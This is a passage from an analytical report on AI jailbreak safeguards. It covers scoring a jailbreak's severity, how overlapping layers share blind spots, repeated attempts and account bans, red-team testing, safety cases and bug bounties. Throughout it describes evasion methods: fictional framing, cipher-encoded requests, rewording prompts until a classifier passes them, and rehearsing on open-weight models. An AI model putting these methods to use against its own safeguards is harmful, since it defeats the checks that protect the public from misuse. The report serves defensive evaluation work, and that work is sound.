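Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for a single answer may yield one exploit, while a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task could let the model carry out much of an attack. The CNAS proposal also bases the response on the assessment. For a minor jailbreak, the government might accept a patch. More serious ones could justify wider changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, in extreme cases, ending public access. Officials could also help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target, which would not burden the model's users.

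CNAS wants government testers to reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, then try the attack on models from across the industry. This would have been useful in June 2026, when most of the public evidence on the Amazon finding came from Anthropic.

### The Amazon finding on the scale

Capability gain determines the Amazon finding's score. If there was no gain, as Anthropic's tests of weaker models suggest, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

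The finding would score higher on the other axes. A user can try "fix this code" on any program, which suggests the technique is quite broad. Writing the prompt takes no special skill, although the researchers needed several further steps, some of them manual, to get their test scripts. The technique also became as easy to discover as possible once news reports printed it. So if the same request helped Fable 5 find even some bugs that weaker models miss, the finding might rate much higher on the scale. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the bugs in the report.

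The rule that allows judgement to raise a score might also have applied. One of the listed grounds is a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and has no near-term remedy, which is close to how Moussouris described this one. But Anthropic had a classifier ready within 18 days, so it would be hard to argue that no remedy was available.

Anthropic says it intends to use the scale to calibrate its response to new jailbreaks. A CJS-0 finding would hardly justify a classifier that interrupts routine coding. The decision rule leads to the same conclusion, because if attackers gain nothing from the technique, blocking it prevents no loss. It therefore seems likely that Anthropic added the classifier mainly to provide assurance and less because of the finding's severity, though it has not given this as its reason. The company may also have worried that the technique would work on harder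 bugs, and it had not finished the scale when it decided to add the classifier.

### Microsoft's criteria for Windows

Software companies have long had to decide which weaknesses deserve an urgent response. Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses for Windows, which it first released in 2018 and last revised in May 2026. It begins with two questions:

1. Does the reported vulnerability defeat the purpose of a security boundary or feature?
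2. Is it severe enough to meet the bar for servicing?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of the month. If either answer is no, it will only consider a fix for a later version of Windows, though it can make exceptions.

A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust. For example, one user of a computer should not be able to read another user's files without permission. Microsoft intends to fix vulnerabilities that break such boundaries. It also intends to fix those that defeat security features it expects to give robust protection, such as BitLocker, which encrypts a disk so that a thief cannot read it while the computer is off.

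Microsoft has a different policy for what it calls defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but have limits by design. One of them, address space layout randomisation, places the parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who has found an overflow like the one in FreeType doesn't know which address to target. If someone bypasses this feature, Microsoft will not issue an update by default, because the attacker would still need a vulnerability in a boundary, or a trick such as deceiving the user, to do harm. It still pays for reports about some of these features and keeps improving many of them in new releases.

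Defence-in-depth features in Windows also block almost no legitimate work. Most people never notice, for example, that their programs sit at random positions in memory. Under the decision rule, a safeguard like that is worth having even if it stops few attacks, while a classifier that blocks novelists or programmers has to stop more to justify the work it blocks.

A developer could apply the same distinction to AI safeguards. In the invented report, the retrained model is the main safeguard and the classifier is the backup. If a story fools the classifier but the model still refuses to write the program, no harm follows, and the developer can wait to add the story to the next round of training.

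Fable 5's classifiers are harder to categorise because they act as a security boundary but have the limits of a defence-in-depth feature. They separate the public from abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved users of Mythos 5, which helps to explain why officials treated a bypass as urgent even though the exposed work was routine. But some jailbreaks will get past them. For the Amazon finding, the answer to Microsoft's first question would probably be yes, because Fable 5 did something its safeguards were meant to stop. If there was no capability gain, the answer to the second would be no, and the fix could have waited for the next version.

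## How much protection an extra layer adds

The decision rule counts only attacks that would have succeeded without the new safeguard, so the developer has to estimate how many attacks get past both the old layer and the new one. Suppose the retrained model in the invented report misses 10 per cent of attacks, and so does the classifier. If the layers miss attacks independently, the classifier catches 90 per cent of the attacks the model lets through, and only 1 per cent of all attacks get past both.

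Independence here means that when one layer misses an attack, the other is no more or less likely to miss it too. Real layers may do better or worse than this. Together they miss nothing if they never miss the same attack, and 10 per cent of attacks if they always do. The developer cannot work out the combined miss rate from the individual rates alone.

The calculation also assumes that either layer can stop an attack alone. If the system blocks a request only when both layers flag it, the pair misses 19 per cent of attacks, more than one layer would miss alone. Anthropic's two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similar limit, because the second stage never receives an attack that the probe scored as harmless. Developers accept such arrangements because false positives add up when every layer can block on its own.

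### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Engineers studied shared weaknesses in the 1980s, when they tried to make software more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

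The idea came from hardware, where engineers often assume that spare parts fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why software is different: some inputs are harder than others for programmers in general, so programs written by separate teams still tend to fail on the same inputs.

Their mathematics also applies to attacks. Let θ(x) be the probability that a layer misses attack x. If a developer builds two layers separately but by the same general process, both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all attacks gives:

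joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the miss rate for independent layers. The variance measures how much attacks differ in how hard they are to detect. It is zero only if all attacks are equally hard to detect. Otherwise, the two layers together miss more attacks than multiplying their miss rates predicts.

Suppose 10 per cent of attack techniques defeat each layer 91 per cent of the time, and the other 90 per cent of techniques defeat it 1 per cent of the time. Each layer still misses 10 per cent of attacks on average:

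0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.10

But the pair misses 8.3 per cent:

0.10 × 0.91² + 0.90 × 0.01² ≈ 0.083

Nearly all the remaining misses come from the difficult techniques, and further layers of the same kind do little about them.

| Number of layers | Misses if layers are independent | Misses in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 3.9% |

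The developer would do much better by improving one of the two layers against the difficult techniques. If that layer missed them 10 per cent of the time instead of 91 per cent, the two layers together would miss 0.9 per cent of all attacks.

Even the 8.3 per cent figure is optimistic if attackers can find out which techniques are hard to detect. Once they all use those techniques, the same two layers miss 83 per cent of attempts.

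### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar reflections to determine whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers used a different set for each one so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

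The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than independence would predict, and on some cases eight of the 27 failed. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

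Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this problem. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. The experiment shows that keeping teams apart is not enough to make their failures independent. But a single experiment with students cannot show how strongly failures coincide in other software, let alone in AI safeguards.

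A developer cannot easily prove that two layers fail independently when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. Two layers that each miss one attack in a thousand would together miss one in a million if they were independent. To support that figure directly at 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need to run about three million attacks without both layers missing the same one.

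### Choosing a layer with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same attacks are difficult for both layers. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied a more general version of the model to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack. If detectors A and B miss attacks at average rates Q_A and Q_B, then:

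joint miss rate = Q_A × Q_B + covariance of their misses

The covariance is positive if both detectors tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if one tends to catch what the other misses. When it is negative, the pair does better than two independent detectors would. In some experiments with diverse software, the covariance was far larger than the product of the individual failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks because defenders don't know which attack will come next. They are responding to an objection security engineers sometimes make, that probability doesn't apply because attackers know what they are doing.

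They distinguish three ways to make layers fail differently:

- **Separation** keeps the layers away from common causes of failure, for example by running them on different computers or giving the work to different teams.
- **Forced diversity** makes the builders use different methods, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.
- **Tailored diversity** makes each layer strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

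Separation helps against some threats and not others. The internet's address system relies on 13 root servers, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that physically destroying all of them would take nearly 13 times as much effort as destroying one. But if all the servers ran the same flawed software, an attacker who found a way into one could enter the others with little extra effort.

Tailored diversity can make a worse detector the sensible choice. Suppose half of the attacks on the invented developer's model ask for prose fiction, and the other half ask for plays, poems and other forms. The retrained model resists the prose requests well and the others badly. The developer can add one of two detectors. Within each half of the attacks, whether the detector misses an attack is independent of whether the model does.

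| Layer | Misses on prose | Misses on other forms | Average by itself | Joint miss rate with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1% | 19% | 10% | n/a |
| Detector A | 1% | 9% | 5% | 0.86% |
| Detector B | 28% | 2% | 15% | 0.33% |

Detector B misses three times as many attacks as detector A when each works alone, but fewer attacks get through when this model is paired with detector B. Attackers would also gain less by changing technique. If they all switched to plays and poems, the model would let through 1.7 per cent of attempts with detector A and 0.4 per cent with detector B.

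Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody can know a detector's chance of missing each possible attack. They suggest estimating miss rates for each type of attack, which is more practical and still shows where two detectors overlap. A single average miss rate for each detector would have led the developer to choose detector A.

### Layers around an AI model

Two classifiers are likely to share blind spots if the developer trained them on the same data or built them from the same base model, a general-purpose model that developers train further for particular tasks. For instance, if the base model's training data included very little Morse code, both classifiers may fail to detect a harmful request written in it.

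A probe may be a better layer to add to a classifier. An attacker who writes in a cipher needs the main model to understand it, or the answer will be useless. The probe uses the main model's computations, so it may detect harmful meaning that a smaller classifier cannot decode. Anthropic's formula for Sonnet 4.5 loses part of this advantage because it averages the two scores, so a low score from a fooled classifier reduces the combined score.

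Other kinds of safeguard fail for reasons mostly unrelated to how an attacker words the prompt. An identity check can keep out a stranger who has a working jailbreak, but not one who has stolen a customer's login. A restriction on web addresses fails if it leaves data another way out, as OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak did. Offline monitoring can detect that an account has made suspicious requests for a week, but it may come too late to stop someone who needs only one answer.

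These layers can still depend on each other in less obvious ways. If human reviewers see only the conversations that a classifier flags, they will never find the attacks it misses. A developer that counts the classifier and the reviewers as two layers then overestimates its protection.

A patch and a detector built from the same report may miss the same variants. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related problem in ordinary software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

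In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of techniques are difficult, the classifier catches 90 per cent of attacks on its own. But because of this overlap, adding it to the retrained model reduces the share of attacks that succeed only from 10 to 8.3 per cent. The classifier prevents fewer than two attacks in a hundred, compared with the nine it would prevent if the layers were independent. That would cut its benefit in the decision rule by about four-fifths.

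The developer could reduce the overlap by training the classifier on attacks that still get past the retrained model, or by having it look for password-stealing code instead of the fictional framing.

### Repeated attempts

So far, each attacker has had one attempt. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

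An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has the 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once mentioned earlier. If an extra layer cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1 per cent, the figure for 100 attempts falls to about 10 per cent, but it returns to 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts. A persistent attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success. This would seriously hinder someone typing prompts by hand but add little difficulty for someone using a program that sends them automatically.

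Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one technique in ten works 10 per cent of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is again 1 per cent, but an attacker who picks a technique at random and repeats it 100 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of success, because repetition helps only if the chosen technique can work.

Attackers who change their methods can do much better. They can study each refusal and revise the prompt, as OpenAI's automated attacker did with ChatGPT Atlas, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. They can also practise on an open-weight model that resembles the target and send the hosted model only their best prompts. After one success, they can reuse the prompt or publish it. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish the first intrusion through a new hole from later ones because intruders may exploit the hole intensively until someone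 closes it.

Account bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer notices and closes the account. An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds or the account closes then succeeds with probability:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17 per cent

If the developer notices 20 per cent of failed attempts, the probability falls to about 5 per cent. These figures are for one account. With five accounts, an attacker would have about a 60 per cent chance in the first case and 22 per cent in the second. Bans are therefore much more useful when new accounts are hard to get, for example because each one needs a verified identity or a different payment card.

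A detector can also help the developer decide which accounts to close, because it shows which users keep trying a patched attack. But the developer has to avoid closing the accounts of novelists and security engineers whose harmless requests resemble attacks.

### Can more protection make a system less safe?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra layer of protection can make a system less safe. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. He noted that officials have good reasons to act visibly after a disaster, even when they are unsure what caused it. An AI company could have similar reasons after a widely reported jailbreak.

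Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length from Sagan's three-part argument. One part is that an extra component can disable all the others. In his example of aircraft engines, Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the remaining engines, perhaps by starting a fire. If each engine has a small chance p of failing during a flight, an aircraft with one engine crashes with probability p. With two engines the probability is about 0.8p, because either engine's failure could destroy the other but both rarely fail separately. With three it rises to about 1.2p, which is worse than having one. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

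Another part of the argument is that people take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews.

Finally, people may take greater risks because they trust the extra protection. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, and managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second one. They treated the second seal as an independent backup, but the cold had made both seals less flexible, so both could fail together.

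Several researchers thought Sagan had gone too far. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts the argument as a warning but says it doesn't prove that more guards would not help. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. In Bunn's version, each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, so the force's effectiveness never falls to zero. Four guards would be about 76 per cent effective in Sagan's model and about 92 per cent in Bunn's. Neither had data to show which model was more accurate.

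Bunn adds that a larger force can solve some of its own problems. It has enough people to require two guards for critical tasks, which makes it harder for a guard secretly helping the attackers to do damage. Guards who think they can win are also less likely to run away.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, show that the value of an extra component depends on its cost and on how common failures from a shared cause are. They call unqualified criticism of redundancy misguided and recommend working on the shared causes instead.

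Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a guard force. In the simulation, infiltration by insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the effect worse. Overconfidence made the system more vulnerable to insiders but did not cause a backfire by itself. The simulation is weak evidence for Sagan's hypotheses because it was built mostly from them.

The engine fire is probably the least worrying comparison for AI safeguards, because a classifier that misses an attack doesn't usually stop the next layer from working. There are exceptions. For example, if a monitoring system stores successful jailbreaks, someone who stole those records could learn how to get past several layers at once.

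Engineers may spend less time on a patch if they expect a classifier to catch whatever it misses, and the classifier team may make the same assumption about the patch. Norman also warns that dedicated workers defeat security measures that get in their way, for example by propping open locked doors. If a classifier keeps blocking a programmer's work, the programmer may learn to reword requests until they pass, and share the wording with colleagues.

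Overconfidence is harder to separate from the reason for having safeguards. Anthropic was able to offer Fable 5 to the public because it trusted its safeguards. Using better safeguards to release a more capable model may be reasonable, but users then get much of the benefit through access to the model, and the overall risk may not fall.

To address such uncertainty, Bunn proposes holding exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, and studying how the results change with the size of the guard force. He wants independent teams to design the exercises because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might be shirking. An AI developer could similarly ask outsiders to attack its model with and without the new layer, and count the attacks that only the new layer stops.

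## Testing whether the added safeguard works

Suppose the developer in the invented report has retrained its model to refuse the thriller request and has also built the classifier. It can test the classifier by replaying the reported attack, trying variants it kept out of the training data, letting skilled testers adapt their attacks, and comparing the whole system with and without the classifier. Each test takes more effort than the last and gives better evidence. Only the comparison measures what the classifier adds to the retrained model.

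### Replaying the attack

The developer sends the original thriller request a few hundred times and counts how often a working program comes back. This catches basic mistakes, such as failing to connect an effective classifier to the mobile app. The developer can also keep the prompt as a regression test for later updates.

A filter that blocks one exact sentence would pass this test. OpenAI's first block on the gory image prompt might have passed it too.

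Replaying the attack is an even weaker test of the classifier once the patch works. If the retrained model refuses the request 99 times in 100, the developer will see almost no successful attacks, however bad the classifier is. To test the classifier, the developer has to check whether it flagged each request, or put it in front of the old model and replay the attack there.

### Trying new variants

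Next, the developer needs attacks that were not in the classifier's training data. It could generate 1,000 rewordings, train on 800 and test on the other 200. But if one language model wrote all 1,000, the test prompts will closely resemble the training prompts and the classifier will look better than it is. Holding out whole styles is a harder test. For example, the developer could train the classifier on thrillers and film scripts, then test it on stage plays, poems and letters. Ideally, someone outside the team would write some of the test prompts.

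Once the developer has studied the attacks that the safeguard missed in a test set and retrained on them, a high score on the same set is only weak evidence of how well the safeguard will handle new attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well the monitors around its GPT-5.6 models did on a fixed set of difficult examples. The set included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations picked out by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples. The monitors caught 94.8 per cent of the biology examples and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity ones. They may do better on ordinary misuse, since OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, but worse against a determined attacker.

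### What Anthropic's 99 per cent means

Anthropic says its new Fable 5 classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The test behind that figure was somewhere between a replay and a test of variants. The result is good evidence that the classifier will usually stop someone who copies "fix this code" from a news report, but it isn't evidence about other techniques.

Anthropic did not publish its sample size, and its figure of "over 99%" could come from either a small test or a large one. If one of 200 test prompts got through, the true miss rate could still be above 2 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If 50 of 10,000 got through, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 0.6 per cent.

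It is also unclear how much the test prompts differed from each other and from the training data. They might have been the same three words attached to many different programs, or many different ways of asking for a repair. Varied requests would be much better evidence, because an attacker whose request fails will reword it.

The safeguard's remaining misses might be random, in which case an attacker could resend one prompt until it worked. Or a few wordings might get through every time, and an attacker who found one could share it. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make both cases less serious, but doesn't explain how it judged this.

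Anthropic also did not report how often the technique worked before the change. Without the old safeguards' results on the same prompts, people outside the company can't tell from the figure how many of the attacks the new classifier stops would otherwise have got through.

### Letting testers adapt

To imitate attackers who revise their prompts, a developer uses a red team, a group that tries to break the system on the developer's behalf.

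Red teams are most useful when they know more than an attacker would. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see the classifiers' verdicts during testing. This access lets testers probe likely weak points systematically instead of guessing. It also keeps the developer from overrating a safeguard that works only because attackers don't know its details, which they may learn later. OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything these organisations found.

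The developer has to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack. For the Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues listed the topics a full answer should cover and counted an attack as successful only if the answer covered a minimum number of them. They also had answers graded on whether they showed technical understanding and gave concrete steps. Without a rule like this, a tester could claim success for a paragraph anyone could find in an encyclopaedia, and the developer could dismiss a dangerous answer because it left out a step.

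Safeguards have often failed against skilled testers. In 2025, researchers found that adaptive attackers could defeat most published defences. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones with further testing.

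It is more useful to ask how much work it takes to break a safeguard than whether anyone can break it, because someone nearly always can. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. A difference like that could matter a great deal to an attacker with limited time.

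This is why developers report hours of testing. Anthropic's red-teamers spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak of the original Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues credit UK AISI, the US government's CAISI and FAR.AI with testing versions of the 2026 successor, and HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, with supporting the red-teaming. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated testing from the security company Gray Swan. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes Anthropic as saying it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", which does not rule out less severe ones.

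Hours spent testing for one kind of jailbreak can also provide little evidence about another. Despite the long search for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a narrow one within a week. A developer that wants to know whether small rewordings get past a new classifier needs testers to look for them specifically.

### Comparing the system with and without the layer

To find out whether the added classifier is necessary, the developer has to test four versions of the system: the old model and the retrained one, each with and without the classifier. If a red team tests only the retrained model with the classifier and fails to break it, the retraining alone may have been enough to stop the attacks. Everything else should stay the same across the four versions, including the number of attempts, the time limit and the grading. The graders should not know which version produced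 an answer.

The table gives invented results for the password stealer. Each figure is the share of attempts that produced a working program.

| System | Original request | New variants | Attacks adapted to that system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Old model with classifier | 0.8% | 15% | 50% |
| Retrained model | 0.5% | 12% | 40% |
| Retrained model with classifier | 0% | 9% | 30% |

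Adding the classifier to the retrained model lowers the replays' success rate by only half a percentage point, because retraining already stops nearly all the replays that worked on the old model. The developer could still truthfully announce that the classifier stops 99 per cent of successful replays on the old model.

Testing on new variants better shows how much the classifier helps. It stops three-quarters of the variants that beat the old model but only a quarter of those that beat the retrained one, because the classifier and the retrained model tend to miss the same attacks. The developer should therefore use the drop from 12 to 9 per cent in the decision rule, or the drop from 40 to 30 per cent if most attackers are skilled enough to adapt.

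To save time on the variants, the developer can test the retrained model first, then run the classifier only on the conversations in which the model produced a working program. If 120 of 1,000 variants get past the model and the classifier blocks 30 of those, it stops 25 per cent of them, with a margin of error from roughly 18 to 33 per cent. If the patch is very good, 1,000 attempts may yield only five successes, which is too few to judge the classifier. The developer would then need to collect more attacks that beat the patch before testing it.

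The shortcut doesn't work for adaptive attacks. Testers who know about the classifier will disguise their prompts to get past it, so the attacks they find will differ from those found by testers who face the model alone. The developer needs separate teams of similar skill, with the same amount of time, and should assign people to them at random. It should send the same harmless requests to each version, since the decision rule also depends on the rise in wrongly blocked work.

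OpenAI ran part of such a comparison on GPT-5.6 Sol. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated red-teaming to search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks. After OpenAI added further mitigations, it succeeded on none.

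The fall from 83 to 10 per cent is strong evidence that the blocking safeguards helped stop this attack, which OpenAI chose because it was the best it had found, but it doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed. The fall from 10 per cent to zero is weaker evidence, because OpenAI measured it by replaying an attack it had just used to improve the safeguards. UK AISI's results on the same model suggest that other attacks still worked.

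The monitor results in the same document suggest that a second check can add little. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reports that the monitors caught 74.9 per cent of harmful prompts, 79.8 per cent of harmful answers and 80.6 per cent overall. If all three figures come from the same conversations, checking both prompts and answers caught less than one more case in a hundred than checking answers alone.

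### Arguing that the whole system is safe enough

Even after a good comparison, the developer doesn't know whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To argue that it is, the developer can write a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer can argue that a weak model has no dangerous abilities, but for a more capable model like Fable 5, it has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

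UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for building such an argument:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep attackers from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
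4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and show the reasoning to outsiders.

The first step, writing down what the safeguard must achieve, is easy to skip. Until developers have done this, they can't judge whether blocking 99 per cent of attacks is enough. In the invented report, the requirement might be that nobody without programming skills can get a working password stealer in less than a month of trying.

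*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer might quantify a requirement of this kind. The hypothetical attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long the safeguards delay that tester.

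The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. It leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time a banned user would need to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The extra time goes into a model of the attacker's chances. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model can make Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes a further E(r) days, then:

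chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

In other words, the attacker gets just as far, but later. Many attackers will have given up by then. The developer estimates how long people are willing to keep trying, averages the chance of success over those times, and calculates:

yearly risk = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

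It makes the same calculation for a world without the model and subtracts the result. What remains is the risk the model adds.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a serious attack. Half of them give up after one month and half after three. The red team finds that safeguards triple the time an attack takes, so three months of work with them gets an attacker as far as one month without them.

| Situation | Chance of success after one month | Chance of success after three months | Successful attacks a year |
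|---|---|---|---|
| No model available | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25 |

The model adds 5.45 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.7 with them. If the developer has set its limit at one, it can release the model. The developer could also repeat the calculation without the new classifier to see how much of the reduction comes from the classifier.

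Clymer and colleagues add three rules to keep the estimate valid. The developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the limit, and it keeps testing after release. If the tests predict that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month. To check whether a month is soon enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

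That reasoning suits long projects. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks with a model's help take dozens to hundreds of exchanges, which would give the developer some time to react. The reasoning applies poorly to the invented report, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

The estimate is also uncertain because experts have to guess how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist. The researchers call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They suggest erring on the side of caution, but warn that too much caution raises false alarms and burdens companies needlessly. The estimate also depends heavily on each attacker having to work out how to evade the safeguard. Once someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, E(r) falls to almost zero for everyone who reads it.

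### Testing after release

A red team may have a few dozen members, while a released model may have millions of users. Bug bounties let a developer draw on some of those users by paying them to report any flaws they find. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards.

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours, it adds the jailbreaks it finds to the training data for its model and classifiers. Its red team also keeps working, and searches social media and criminal forums as an attacker would.

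If a bounty programme receives few reports, the safeguard may be strong, or the reward may be too small for the work involved. A skilled person who would spend 200 hours on a jailbreak for $1,000 could earn more from other work or by selling the jailbreak to someone else. A developer that cites the lack of reports as evidence that the safeguard works should at least publish the reward, the number of active participants and roughly how long they spent.

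Developers also need to repeat their own tests, because both the attacks and the product change. OpenAI says it will run automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use, and will reproduce, mitigate and retest each reported jailbreak. According to ITPro, Anthropic now lets the public model, Fable 5.1, search for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. A test from June that counted every discovered vulnerability as a failure would now count permitted behavior as a failure.

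### Who grades the fix

Most figures on how well a safeguard works come from the company that built it. That company chooses the attacks, the grading rules and the results to publish, and it loses money if the fix looks inadequate. The figures can be too favorable even without dishonesty, because a team that has just spent two weeks on a classifier may stop looking for variants of the attack once the scores are good.

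Clymer and colleagues try to correct for this through the red team's incentives. They want testers who earn large sums for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company. Testers should also be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for and have at least the same resources. Outside testing firms meet part of this standard, but a firm that hopes for another contract may hesitate to embarrass its client.

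Government testers don't depend on the developer for income, but they do depend on it for access. ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found a universal jailbreak, but that AISI could not verify the final fix. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix works.

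Another problem is that the public may learn about outside tests only from the company whose model was tested. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists no post about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, so the finding is public because OpenAI chose to include it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, but a company can also leave one out. Anthropic likewise made CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards public, but without the test results behind it.

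A developer could make its own tests more convincing without giving attackers much help. It could state before testing what result would count as failure, let an outside group write and keep the attack variants, and publish the number of prompts, the number of retries and the success rates with and without the new safeguard. Anthropic could have done most of this for the Fable 5 classifier without revealing any working prompts.

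## What added safeguards cost in usefulness

The thriller classifier may stop attacks that get past the retrained model, but it will also block some legitimate requests from novelists and programmers. When any layer can block a request by itself, no layer can undo another's block. Adding a layer therefore can't let more attacks through, but it can't reduce the number of wrongly blocked requests either.

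Suppose one classifier blocks a share f₁ of harmless requests and a second blocks a share f₂. If their mistakes are independent, together they block:

f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

The last term is tiny when both rates are low, so the combined false positive rate is almost the sum of the two. Two classifiers that each block 0.1 per cent of harmless requests block almost 0.2 per cent together, and ten block about 1 per cent. The total is lower if the classifiers wrongly block the same requests, but such classifiers are also likely to miss the same attacks.

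### Ten attacks in a million requests

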